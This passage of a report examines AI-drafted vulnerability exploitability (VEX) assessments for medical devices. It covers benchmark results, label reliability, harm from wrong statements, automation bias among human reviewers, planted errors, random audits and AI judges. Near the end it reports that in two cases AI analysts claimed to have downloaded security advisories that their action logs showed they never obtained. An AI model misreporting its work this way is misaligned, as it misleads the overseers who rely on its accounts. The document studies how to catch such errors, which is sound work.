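| Gemma 4, SCARVA | 58.3% | 35.2% | 87.0% | 75.9% |
| Gemma 4, VEX-Bench | 64.4% | 31.5% | 98.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen 3.8, SCARVA | 66.7% | 57.4% | 96.3% | 55.6% |
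| Qwen 3.8, VEX-Bench | 69.9% | 40.7% | 100% | 98.1% |

VEX-Bench's procedure scored slightly higher overall, but still far below the best agents on the original VEX-Bench cases. SCARVA's cases therefore seem harder, at least for these two models. C and C++ programs often include a library's code directly or select it at build time, so an agent may struggle to tell which code the product contains.

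The procedure strongly affected the type of mistake. With VEX-Bench's instructions, Qwen 3.8 made almost no errors on unaffected applications but missed 59% of the exploitable flaws, compared with 43% under SCARVA's. Barsch and colleagues suggest that the agent missed more because it lacked the library's source code. The fixed order of categories may also contribute, because "vulnerable" comes last. A manufacturer should therefore test a model with the instructions and source material it will use in practice.

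There is still no direct comparison of the model generations, because neither paper reports results for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 on SCARVA's cases, or for the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families on VEX-Bench. These two families are the newest in either test, and later models may do better.

### How reliable the "correct" answers are

All of these scores depend on human judgements, which can also be wrong. For VEX-Bench, five expert annotators first labelled the same 15 cases independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.667, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They therefore agreed only moderately before discussing the criteria.

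They then divided up the remaining cases, and reviewers confirmed 88.3% of the labels unchanged, which would be 53 of 60. The reviewers changed about one first label in eight, but the true error rate may be higher because they could see the label they were checking. The final labels are more reliable than the first ones, but could easily still contain a few mistakes. With only 22 affected cases in the set, two wrong labels could change the order of the leading models.

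SCARVA's "affected" labels rest on known exploits, which are strong evidence. The "not affected" labels are less certain, since nobody can prove that no attack exists. Some of the flaws, such as Heartbleed, are also so well known that a model may recall the answer instead of working it out, which would make the test too easy in those cases.

At Siemens Healthineers, the expert's decision serves as the correct answer, and the experts may have seen the AI's draft before they made it. Even without that influence, the true accuracy of CVE-LLM could differ from the published 86%. Suppose the experts are right 95% of the time:

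- If the model disagrees with the expert in all the cases where the expert is wrong, its true accuracy is 86% + 5% = 91%.
- If the model repeats all of the experts' mistakes, its true accuracy is 86% − 5% = 81%.

The lower figure matters because CVE-LLM learned from the same experts' past assessments. If the experts regularly make a mistake, CVE-LLM is likely to repeat it in its drafts, and the comparison then counts it as correct.

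Neither CVE-LLM paper measures how often two experts at the company would agree, but research on severity ratings gives some reason to doubt that they would do so consistently. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each. For a Chrome flaw that an attacker could exploit through a web page, about 70% chose "network" as the attack vector, in line with the official guidance, and 30% chose "local". For an Adobe Acrobat flaw involving a malicious document, about 60% correctly chose "local" and 40% chose "network".

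Such a choice can change the outcome. In the Intel case, choosing "network" instead of "local" would have raised the exploitability score from 0.8 to 1.2, which might have put it above the company's threshold.

When 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. The inconsistencies had more to do with unclear metrics than with inexperience. Wunder and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of ratings fell into a different severity category from the one in the National Vulnerability Database.

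These studies tested the base metrics, not the status or the environmental metrics that a manufacturer's experts fill in. Wunder and colleagues chose to focus on metrics that require little knowledge of the affected system. Experts who know their own device well may agree more often, especially if they follow company templates.

In this context, CVE-LLM's score of 0.98 for environmental vectors is surprisingly high. Company templates and metrics that the experts routinely leave blank could each explain much of it. Ghosh and colleagues note that the model still does poorly on rare values. These values may occur in the cases where a product's protections are unusual and an expert's judgement is most needed.

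A manufacturer could test how reliable its experts' answers are as a standard for judging the AI by having two experts assess the same few hundred cases without seeing the AI's drafts or each other's answers. If the experts disagree on the status in 10% of cases, an AI that differs from one of them in 14% may be almost as reliable as a second expert. If they disagree in only 2%, most of the AI's differences are probably mistakes.

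## How a wrong assessment reaches customers

If the reviewer accepts a wrong draft or never opens it, the mistake can reach customers in two forms: a VEX statement that their software reads and a comment that their staff read. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) points out that the VEX format communicates a judgement but does not verify it. A hospital that wants to check the statement has to repeat the manufacturer's work, usually with much less information about the device.

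### A wrong "not affected" status

Suppose a manufacturer issues a VEX statement marking a patient monitoring station "not affected" by a CVE, when the station in fact runs the vulnerable code. The hospital's security staff load the statement into their scanner, which still matches the component to the CVE but hides the alert. Nobody asks for a patch or restricts access to the station. An attacker already inside the hospital's network could then use the flaw to read patient data or shut the station down, and staff could lose sight of patients' vital signs until someone restores it.

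Whether the alert disappears depends on the tool. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange(VEX)*, from the documentation for the open-source scanner CVE Binary Tool, describes a report with such alerts filtered out. DefectDojo, which collects findings from many scanners, keeps the finding but gives it the lowest rank, "Info", and stores the producer's reason with it.

Many scanners ignore VEX statements. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, gave seven tools an SBOM with a VEX statement that should have suppressed one alert. Only Dependency-Track suppressed it, and only after a user started the VEX processing by hand. Grype warned that it could not use the statement because it does not support the format. FOSSA showed that VEX data was present but kept reporting the vulnerability. The other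 four kept reporting it without warning. Some vendors updated their tools after learning of the results, so current versions may do better.

If a manufacturer wrongly marked a product "not affected", a hospital using a scanner that ignores VEX would still see the alert, although its staff might dismiss it after reading the manufacturer's comment. The hospital would also see all the false alarms that VEX is meant to remove. As scanners get better at reading VEX, customers will save more time and depend more on the manufacturer being right.

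The hidden alerts can include vulnerabilities that attackers use. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 SBOMs, examined an automatic rule that clears a component if the SBOM shows no chain of dependencies leading to it. Even among SBOMs with apparently usable dependency data, the rule cleared 14 vulnerabilities with known attacks, in 164 SBOMs. These included Spring4Shell and HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, two widely publicised flaws in web software. The study did not establish that any of these clearances was wrong. They are correct if the products never load the components, but an SBOM alone can't confirm that.

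A correct status can also become wrong if the customer changes the settings, as in the MongoDB case. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* defines "not affected" for its container images to mean that the vulnerability is not exploitable "as shipped".

### A wrong version number

At Siemens Healthineers, the customer comment is a shortened version of the internal comment. Ghosh and colleagues report that CVE-LLM can omit or invent details, including the version customers should update to.

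Suppose the fix for an infusion pump is in software version 5.2, but the comment recommends 5.1. The hospital takes its pumps out of use in batches, installs 5.1 and closes the case. The pumps are still vulnerable, but the hospital's records now show them as repaired. An open alert would have reminded someone to look again. A scanner might raise the alert a second time if the manufacturer supplies an SBOM for version 5.1, but not if the VEX statement marks that version as fixed.

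A plausible but wrong version number is more dangerous than one that doesn't exist, because staff who can't find an update will call the manufacturer. Before publication, an ordinary program could compare the recommended version with the manufacturer's list of releases that contain the fix.

A wrong verb can have a similar effect. In the Apache case described earlier, the model wrote that a component "is updated" when the update was still to come. The comment was internal, but if a customer comment had been based on it, a hospital would have read that the update was finished. Staff who had blocked access to the device's web pages as a precaution might then have restored it.

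### A wrong "affected" status

A false warning can disrupt care even though it leaves no vulnerability open. A hospital that receives one for a CT scanner may disconnect the scanner from the network and have staff transfer images by hand, or it may stop using the scanner and send patients elsewhere. Its technicians may spend a night installing an update that the scanner did not need. The manufacturer also has to prepare and test that update, which takes engineers away from work on products that are affected.

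Customers already do much of the checking of security advisories by hand. In interviews for *From Chaos to Consistency* (2024), people who handle them said they occasionally received advisories that did not match their systems and then had to work out which products were affected. The advisories varied in length and quality, and one manufacturer's contained only links.

False alarms can also come from the way a company fills in a VEX file. A developer building a scanner reported in Red Hat's issue tracker that the VEX file for one 2025 vulnerability attached a workaround to 141 products. Only 79 of them were affected, and the file listed the other 62 as not affected. A customer who read only the list of workarounds would have changed settings on 62 products unnecessarily.

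After several false warnings, a hospital may respond more slowly to the next one, which could be real.

### The same errors per 1,000 cases

The results from VEX-Bench, the test of coding agents on open-source projects, show how many of these mistakes a manufacturer might face. In that test, 29.3% of cases were truly affected, which corresponds to 293 in 1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 87.9% and a precision of 76.3%, so it would miss

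293 × (1 − 0.879) ≈ 35

affected products and find the other 258. Its false alarms would number

258 × (1 / 0.763 − 1) ≈ 80.

The table gives the same calculation for GPT-5.5.

| Per 1,000 cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Affected products found | 258 | 213 |
| Affected products missed | 35 | 80 |
| False alarms | 80 | 27 |
| Products correctly cleared | 627 | 680 |
| Accuracy of the drafts | 88% | 89% |

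If people reviewed only the drafts marked "affected" and never made a mistake, they would remove every false alarm, but every miss would reach customers. The published statements would be 96.5% accurate with Opus and 92% accurate with GPT-5.5, even though Opus's drafts are slightly less accurate. About one in ten published "not affected" statements would be wrong with GPT-5.5, compared with one in 21 with Opus.

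Opus gives the better result, but reviewers would have to read 338 of its drafts, compared with 240 from GPT-5.5. At five minutes each, the 98 extra drafts would take just over eight hours and prevent 45 wrong clearances, or about 11 minutes per wrong clearance prevented. That looks like a good use of an expert's time for a hospital device.

These numbers depend heavily on the share of affected products. If 50 in 1,000 were affected and the models' success rates stayed the same, Opus would miss about 6 and raise 107 false alarms, while GPT-5.5 would miss 14 and raise 36. The test is also small. The 35 misses per 1,000 are scaled up from fewer than three per run of 75 cases, and some of those may be failed runs rather than wrong clearances.

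### One mistake in many products

A manufacturer's mistakes are likely to come in groups, although the calculation treats each case as separate. In the Siemens Healthineers archive, one notification leads to 19 assessments on average. If CVE-LLM drafts all 19, it receives the same notification text each time, often with the same component. A misreading can therefore produce the same wrong assessment for every product.

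Templates spread the mistake further, because about 85% of the company's customer comments follow one, and Ghosh and colleagues found the same comments in several business units. Experts were already copying comments before the AI existed, but an expert who reuses a sentence for a familiar device may remember that one model has an extra module. CVE-LLM can write the same sentence for every product in the portfolio overnight, including products whose experts would have written something else.

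For example, the statement "The component is not deployed in the product" could be true of 18 products but false of the nineteenth, which has an optional reporting module. A hospital that owns several of these products would receive the same statement for each. Its staff might take the matching statements as confirmation, although they all came from one judgement.

Templates make related mistakes easier to find. Once the team discovers one wrong comment, it can search its archive for the same sentence and CVE and reopen every match. This works only if the team keeps the published text with the product and software version.

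A second AI model would catch some of these mistakes, but it may also make some of the same ones. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of four representative agents were concentrated in truly affected cases and cases with unreachable code. Those two groups make up 60 of the 75 cases, so some overlap was bound to occur. Within them, the agents often gave different wrong answers, which suggests that comparing two models' answers could still help.

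Mistakes can also spread beyond the manufacturer, because other software relies on its VEX files. Red Hat's *VEX issues that result in false reporting*, an entry in the company's issue tracker, groups faults in the format and accuracy of its VEX data. These faults led to complaints from teams whose services use the Clair scanner. The entry lists five such products or services, including the container registry Quay and reporting for FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Red Hat had not verified that each fault affected each of them.

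### Scaling up to 1.7 million assessments

Applying CVE-LLM's 14% disagreement rate from regular use to the company's 1.7 million monthly assessments gives

1,700,000 × 0.14 = 238,000

disagreements a month. The figure shows how much correction full coverage could require, but it would be wrong to read it as 238,000 errors reaching hospitals, for several reasons:

- The 1.7 million is the number of assessments that complete coverage would need. Nobody has reported how many the company publishes.
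- The 14% comes from 10,000 assessments that experts had made. Products that nobody had assessed before may be easier or harder.
- A disagreement is not always the model's mistake, since the expert can be wrong.
- The rate combines false alarms and missed products, which have very different consequences.
- Experts are supposed to correct the drafts before customers see them.

The disagreements are also not independent. If they came in groups of 19, like the assessments in the archive, 238,000 of them would come from about 12,500 separate misjudgements. The disagreements would then be easier to correct, but each uncorrected misjudgement would affect more devices.

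A wrong clearance that reaches a hospital causes direct harm only if an attacker exploits the flaw there. Google's researchers saw attacks on very few of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how many missed products reviewers let through, how many devices are in use, and how likely an attack on each device is. None of these figures is public.

### Advisories that changed after Log4Shell

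Vendors also publish wrong statements without AI. The best-known examples come from December 2021, when researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that let attackers run their own code on a server. Vendors had to assess large product ranges within days, and many revised their statements.

Some product versions went from "not affected" to "affected". A customer on the Cisco Community forum noted that a Log4j response page had originally listed only versions 2.9.1 and later of a product as affected. An update added three older releases that the vendor had previously cleared, and the customer asked whether these now needed an upgrade. Before the update, customers running those releases had been given a reason not to act.

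Vendors listed some other products as affected and later removed them. Chemical Facility Security News (2021) reported on 17 December that the industrial company Siemens had removed LOGO! Soft Comfort, a program for configuring small controllers, from its list of affected products and added others in the same update. Four days earlier, an administrator had complained in the cisco-voip mailing list's *Log 4j fun* (2021) that Cisco products kept moving in and out of the vulnerable section. One was Expressway, which connects video calls between networks. Cisco's later advisory lists it as confirmed not vulnerable.

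The recommended update also changed. Siemens' *SSA-661247* reports that the fix in Log4j 2.15.0 was incomplete in certain non-default configurations. This second flaw was published on 14 December, and customers then needed version 2.16.0 or 2.12.2. Three days later, its severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 10. A comment recommending 2.15.0 could therefore be reasonable on 13 December and out of date the next day. A model trained on comments from that week might keep recommending 2.15.0 for years.

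Cisco (2021) told customers that any product missing from its Log4Shell advisory counted as not affected, so forgetting to list an affected product had the same effect as wrongly clearing it. Cisco also warned that products it considered not vulnerable might later turn out to be vulnerable. It was still updating the advisory on 31 January 2022, 52 days after first publishing it.

None of these cases has a known link to AI, and the Log4Shell revisions all predate CVE-LLM. Ghosh and colleagues report no mistake that reached a customer, but their comparison does not extend beyond the expert's decision to the published statements. The lack of a public case is weak evidence of safety, because outsiders could rarely recognise one. For example, the revision record in a Siemens advisory names the program that generated the file but not the person or system that made the judgement.

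### Correcting a published statement

A manufacturer corrects a VEX statement by publishing a new version of it. Siemens' *SSA-784507* (2021), an advisory about another Log4j flaw, contains the information that makes this possible: a fixed identifier, a version number, the dates of the first and current releases, and a revision history with a dated summary of each change. The file is in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format for advisories. Its status is "interim" because the investigation was still under way.

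For a wrong "not affected" status, a full correction would involve these steps:

1. The product security team reopens the assessment and looks for the same mistake in other products.
2. It changes the product's status and publishes the file under the same identifier with a higher version number.
3. It adds a revision entry that names the product, the old status and the new one.
4. It contacts customers directly, because a changed file on a website may go unnoticed.
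5. The customer loads the new file, sees the alert again and protects or updates the device.

A team that has found a fault in its reasoning but does not yet know whether the product is affected can change the status to "under investigation". *VEX Status Justification* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), permits this status alongside "not affected", "affected" and "fixed". The change withdraws the clearance immediately, and the hospital can restrict access to the device while it waits for an answer.

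The last step is the least certain, because the manufacturer doesn't control it. In Rosso and colleagues' test, Dependency-Track applied VEX data only when someone triggered it manually, so an old clearance could stay in place until hospital staff processed the new file. Many advisories are still PDFs or other text documents, and a saved copy doesn't change when the manufacturer corrects the original. DefectDojo stores the reason for each clearance, which can at least help staff find the alerts they set aside because of a particular statement.

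Clear revision entries would also help customers judge which manufacturers to trust. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) describes a meeting on government supply chains where participants noted that large companies benefit from showing that vulnerabilities do not affect their products. Several wanted more openness about VEX statements that had proved inaccurate, and one suggested audits. A count of corrections could mislead customers, though, because a manufacturer that rechecks its old clearances will find more mistakes than one that never does.

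## Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Neither Siemens Healthineers nor NVIDIA has published how many wrong drafts its reviewers catch. The closest evidence comes from Bono's trial of phishing analysts. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had wrongly labeled harmless, while analysts who worked without AI missed 17%.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer who accepts a wrong "not affected" draft makes both errors.

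### Planted mistakes in the phishing trial

The agent made no mistakes on the trial's original emails, so Bono created some. To imitate a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached the explanation for a similar harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one. CVE-LLM could mislead a reviewer in a similar way by reusing a comment that was true of a similar device.

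Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm of this kind. The analysts who saw the verdicts also knew that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 20% of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

| Agent's verdict | Share measured | With AI | Without AI |
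|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "not malicious" | Analysts who missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Wrong "malicious" | Analysts who raised the same false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "malicious" | Analysts who reached the same answer | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Analysts who reached the same answer | 86% | 65% |

Only the differences for "not malicious" verdicts were statistically significant. The analysts still investigated emails that the agent flagged as malicious, but they were less careful with those it classified as harmless.

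Bono concludes that analysts gain little from reading the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. He works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. A manufacturer could instead conclude from the same result that its experts should review "not affected" drafts differently, since a mistake in one can leave a hospital device unpatched.

Reviewers also introduce mistakes. The analysts who used AI rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct "not malicious" ones. The next table applies all four rates to the VEX-Bench results, scaled to 1,000 cases.

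| | Claude Opus 4.6, drafts | After review | GPT-5.5, drafts | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "not affected" | 35 | 47 | 80 | 62 |
| False alarms | 80 | 131 | 27 | 110 |

At these rates, review would reduce GPT-5.5's wrong clearances but increase Opus's. The rates may not apply to product security, because the phishing analysts were less accurate than the agent, whereas a product expert often knows things about the device that the AI does not. But review improves the result only if the reviewer's changes are right more often than wrong.

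*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) shows the same effect in a simulation. The simulated analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks among the alerts they review. When they review every alert instead of 12%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%.

### Why people keep a suggested answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, and this anchoring makes a completed draft hard to reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence in its answer. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. A team that sends only uncertain drafts to an expert may therefore gain less than it expects if the expert sees the AI's answer first.

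The software can make reviewers even more likely to accept the draft. At Siemens Healthineers, an expert can fill in all the fields from the draft with one command, but rejecting it may mean writing a new justification and two new comments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. A team could make the effort of accepting and rejecting more equal by leaving the status blank until the reviewer chooses one, and by asking for a short reason for either decision.

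Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but experienced reviewers still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%.

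Studies in education and the military found a similar benefit from expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors gave the wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI's label was wrong, compared with 76% for members of the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy had about 61% lower odds than the public of following wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks.

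*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found stronger effects used paid online participants who had little reason to check carefully. In a legal study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its wrong advice harmed them. However, Bono's analysts were professionals with a financial reason to be accurate, so expertise and incentives may not be enough.

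People can also be biased against AI. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers told them that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, although AI had written both. Some then switched to the supposedly human patch, and some openly admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. A reviewer who distrusts AI might catch more wrong drafts but also reject more correct ones.

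### Rare mistakes and time pressure

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Wrong drafts can be even rarer. In VEX-Bench, about one in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's "not affected" drafts was wrong. The students were not medical experts, so their miss rate probably doesn't apply to product security, but researchers have also observed the effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

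Taking a majority vote made the results slightly worse, because most students missed most of the rare cells. If each person finds a cell with probability p, the chance that a majority of three finds it is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.489, this is 48.4%, slightly lower than for one person. Reopening a case whenever either of two reviewers objects would work better. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 0.511², or 26%, of the cells. In practice they would probably miss more, because reviewers tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

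In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Of 560 assessments with advice, 29 changed from wrong to right and 38 from right to wrong. Changes from right to wrong made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but the experts' answers were further from the truth under time pressure. For product security, this result may be more relevant to severity ratings than to the status, which has only two values.

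### Harder cases and less practice

In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a task can make the remaining human work harder. Designers leave people the tasks they could not automate. People must also step in when the system fails, with less practice than they used to get. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her concern that the automated systems of the time, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

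The experts who now review CVE-LLM's drafts may be in a similar position. Many of them probably learned the work by writing the assessments that the company used to train the model. Their successors may have mostly accepted or corrected the model's drafts instead. Ghosh and colleagues give the departure of knowledgeable experts as one reason to automate, but automation could also make those experts harder to replace.

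The evidence that AI causes such a loss of skill is still thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the best-known example, in which doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies and their detection rate for adenomas, a type of growth, in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the colonoscopy study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. In aviation, automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, and reviewing a vulnerability assessment depends on that kind of skill.

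Security analysts can lose skills when they stop using a tool, according to *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of analyst training that does not measure the effect of AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found signs of learning instead. People without professional security experience did better at judging phishing emails alone after working with an AI assistant. Each person judged only three emails in each phase, so the study can't show what happens over years. Participants also accepted confident answers more readily, whether or not the answers were right.

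A team can guard against skill loss by having each expert complete a few assessments every week without AI. These assessments also provide an independent standard for judging the AI's drafts.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. A product security reviewer could read the notification and the product's records, enter a status and a reason, and only then open the AI's draft.

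Some reviewers will still give up a correct first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36%. Keeping the reviewer's first answer on record and sending disagreements to another expert would therefore be safer than letting the reviewer change that answer without explanation.

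Two experts may also disagree when the draft is correct, as Wunder and colleagues showed for severity ratings. The second expert should therefore look for the fact that explains the disagreement, such as a different software version, instead of just voting.

This remedy loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the expert still has to do most of the assessment, although the AI can write the comments. A team could reserve it for cases where a mistake is likely and hard to notice, such as "not affected" drafts that rely on a device's existing protections.

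### Evidence that the reviewer can check

An explanation helps only if the reviewer can check it more easily than they could solve the problem alone. Otherwise, according to the research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, it can increase over-reliance. A file name and a repeatable search meet this condition, but a fluent paragraph about a device's protections meets it only if it points to a current record of them.

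In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 s |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 s |
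| Confidence bar with optional written reason | 82% | 19.1 s |

The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons without question. The study was small and had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether any of these styles was better than giving no explanation.

The third style could be especially useful for a VEX draft. In the MongoDB case, "Not affected, but affected if an administrator enables Brotli" gives the reviewer a specific setting to check, and it would also be useful to a customer.

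Even a direct link to the code can mislead someone who reads only the linked lines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw in an Android audio driver that both an AI filter and a manual review had missed. The code checked that a value was no greater than 16 before using it to control a loop that wrote to a list of 16 items. The check looked safe, but the value was a 64-bit number that could be negative, and the program later stored it in 32 bits. The number −(2³² − 17) passed the check and then became 17, so the loop wrote past the end of the list.

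Li and colleagues built a system called Evident, in which a language model writes a small program around the relevant code and a conventional analysis tool then checks the full range of possible inputs. Evident dismisses a warning only if this tool rules out the error and further checks find no sign that the program left out important inputs or paths, so the model does not make the final decision.

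A test of Evident used 200 warnings, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. Depending on the model, Evident dismissed 49% to 64% of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision itself, it missed 11 to 18 of the 40 bugs, although its overall accuracy was 2 to 5.5 percentage points higher.

This is stronger evidence for a "not affected" status than any written explanation, but it works only for certain types of flaw and only when the source code is available. It could not have checked the kiosk mode in the Intel case. Checking that would require the draft to link to the configuration of the exact product version.

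### Planted errors

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by including drafts it knows to be wrong among those they review. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a medical study of this type, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and missed omissions about as often as false statements.

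Planted errors might also make reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they judged these correctly. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among these feedback images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels.

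Reviewers should find out soon after each planted draft whether they caught it. They may raise more false alarms if they expect more mistakes, so the team should track false alarms as well as catches. The software must keep planted drafts out of customer statements and training data, even when a reviewer approves them.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%.

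### Random audits of cleared products

An audit that covers only flagged products cannot find the ones that the AI wrongly cleared. In *SecDrift* (2026), a study of AI-written code, two scanners found nothing in six categories of weakness. Human reviewers then examined 90 programs from those categories and found 24 vulnerabilities.

For a product security team, the equivalent is a random sample of "not affected" drafts. If an auditor reassesses n of them and finds no error, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the error rate p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

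p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the sample of 300 drafts mentioned earlier, the limit is 0.99%, or about 1%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the sample size. A lower limit requires a much larger sample:

| Upper limit on the error rate | Drafts needed, all correct | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

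One error among 300 drafts raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every error. If auditors miss 17%, as Bono's analysts did without AI, the limit after a sample of 300 with no errors found rises from 1% to 1.2%. If they see the draft first and miss 46%, it rises to 1.8%. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the draft.

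The team also needs to choose the drafts individually, because drafts for the same notification may share a mistake. Auditing all the drafts for a few notifications would be quicker, but at 19 drafts per notification, 300 drafts cover only about 16 notifications. If the drafts for each notification were either all right or all wrong, finding no errors would only show that the error rate was below about 17%.

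Recall can be poor even when only 1% of the AI's "not affected" drafts are wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 products are affected, and the AI labels 10 of them "affected" and the other 990 products "not affected". Ten of the 990 "not affected" drafts are wrong, or about 1%, but the AI has missed half of the affected products.

### Limits on workload

A daily limit on drafts would give reviewers more time for each one, but none of the studies described here tested such a limit. The pathology result suggests that extra time may not make people less likely to follow wrong advice. A limit would also help only if drafts over the limit stay marked as unreviewed. If the company publishes them anyway, the limit increases the number of published statements that nobody checked.

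Considering the consequences of a mistake can help a team decide how much review is worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example with financial reports. Checking all nine figures in a draft takes 27 minutes, and an error that gets through wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check is therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error.

For a medical device, the threshold could be far lower. If a review takes 5 minutes and a wrong "not affected" status creates 100 hours of work, reviewing every "not affected" draft saves time at any error rate above 5/6,000, or about 0.08%. If reviewers catch only 54% of the mistakes, the threshold rises to about 0.15%. This calculation leaves out harm to patients, which would lower the threshold, and correct drafts that reviewers change by mistake, which would raise it.

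### AI judges as an aid to review

Barsch and colleagues designed SCARVA's judges to make an AI analyst's work easier to audit. A judge checks the analyst's claims against a log of the analyst's actions, gives its own opinion on the status, and awards a total score of up to 20 points. It is not told which model did the analysis. In 11 cases, an analyst claimed to have obtained outside material such as a security advisory. The judges found that the log contradicted two of these claims, because it contained no sign of the download.

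The researchers reviewed 2,757 of the judges' 12,442 checks and found 85% of them correct. They also measured how often a randomly chosen correct assessment would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (last column), where 50% is no better than chance.

| Judge | Reviewed checks that were correct | Correct assessment scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 78% |
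| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 68% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 88% | 67% |
| Muse Glimmer | 85% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 | 79% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 53% |

Only the two strongest judges were good at telling correct assessments from incorrect ones. A team could use their scores to decide which drafts to examine first, but even these scores are too unreliable to use for approving drafts.

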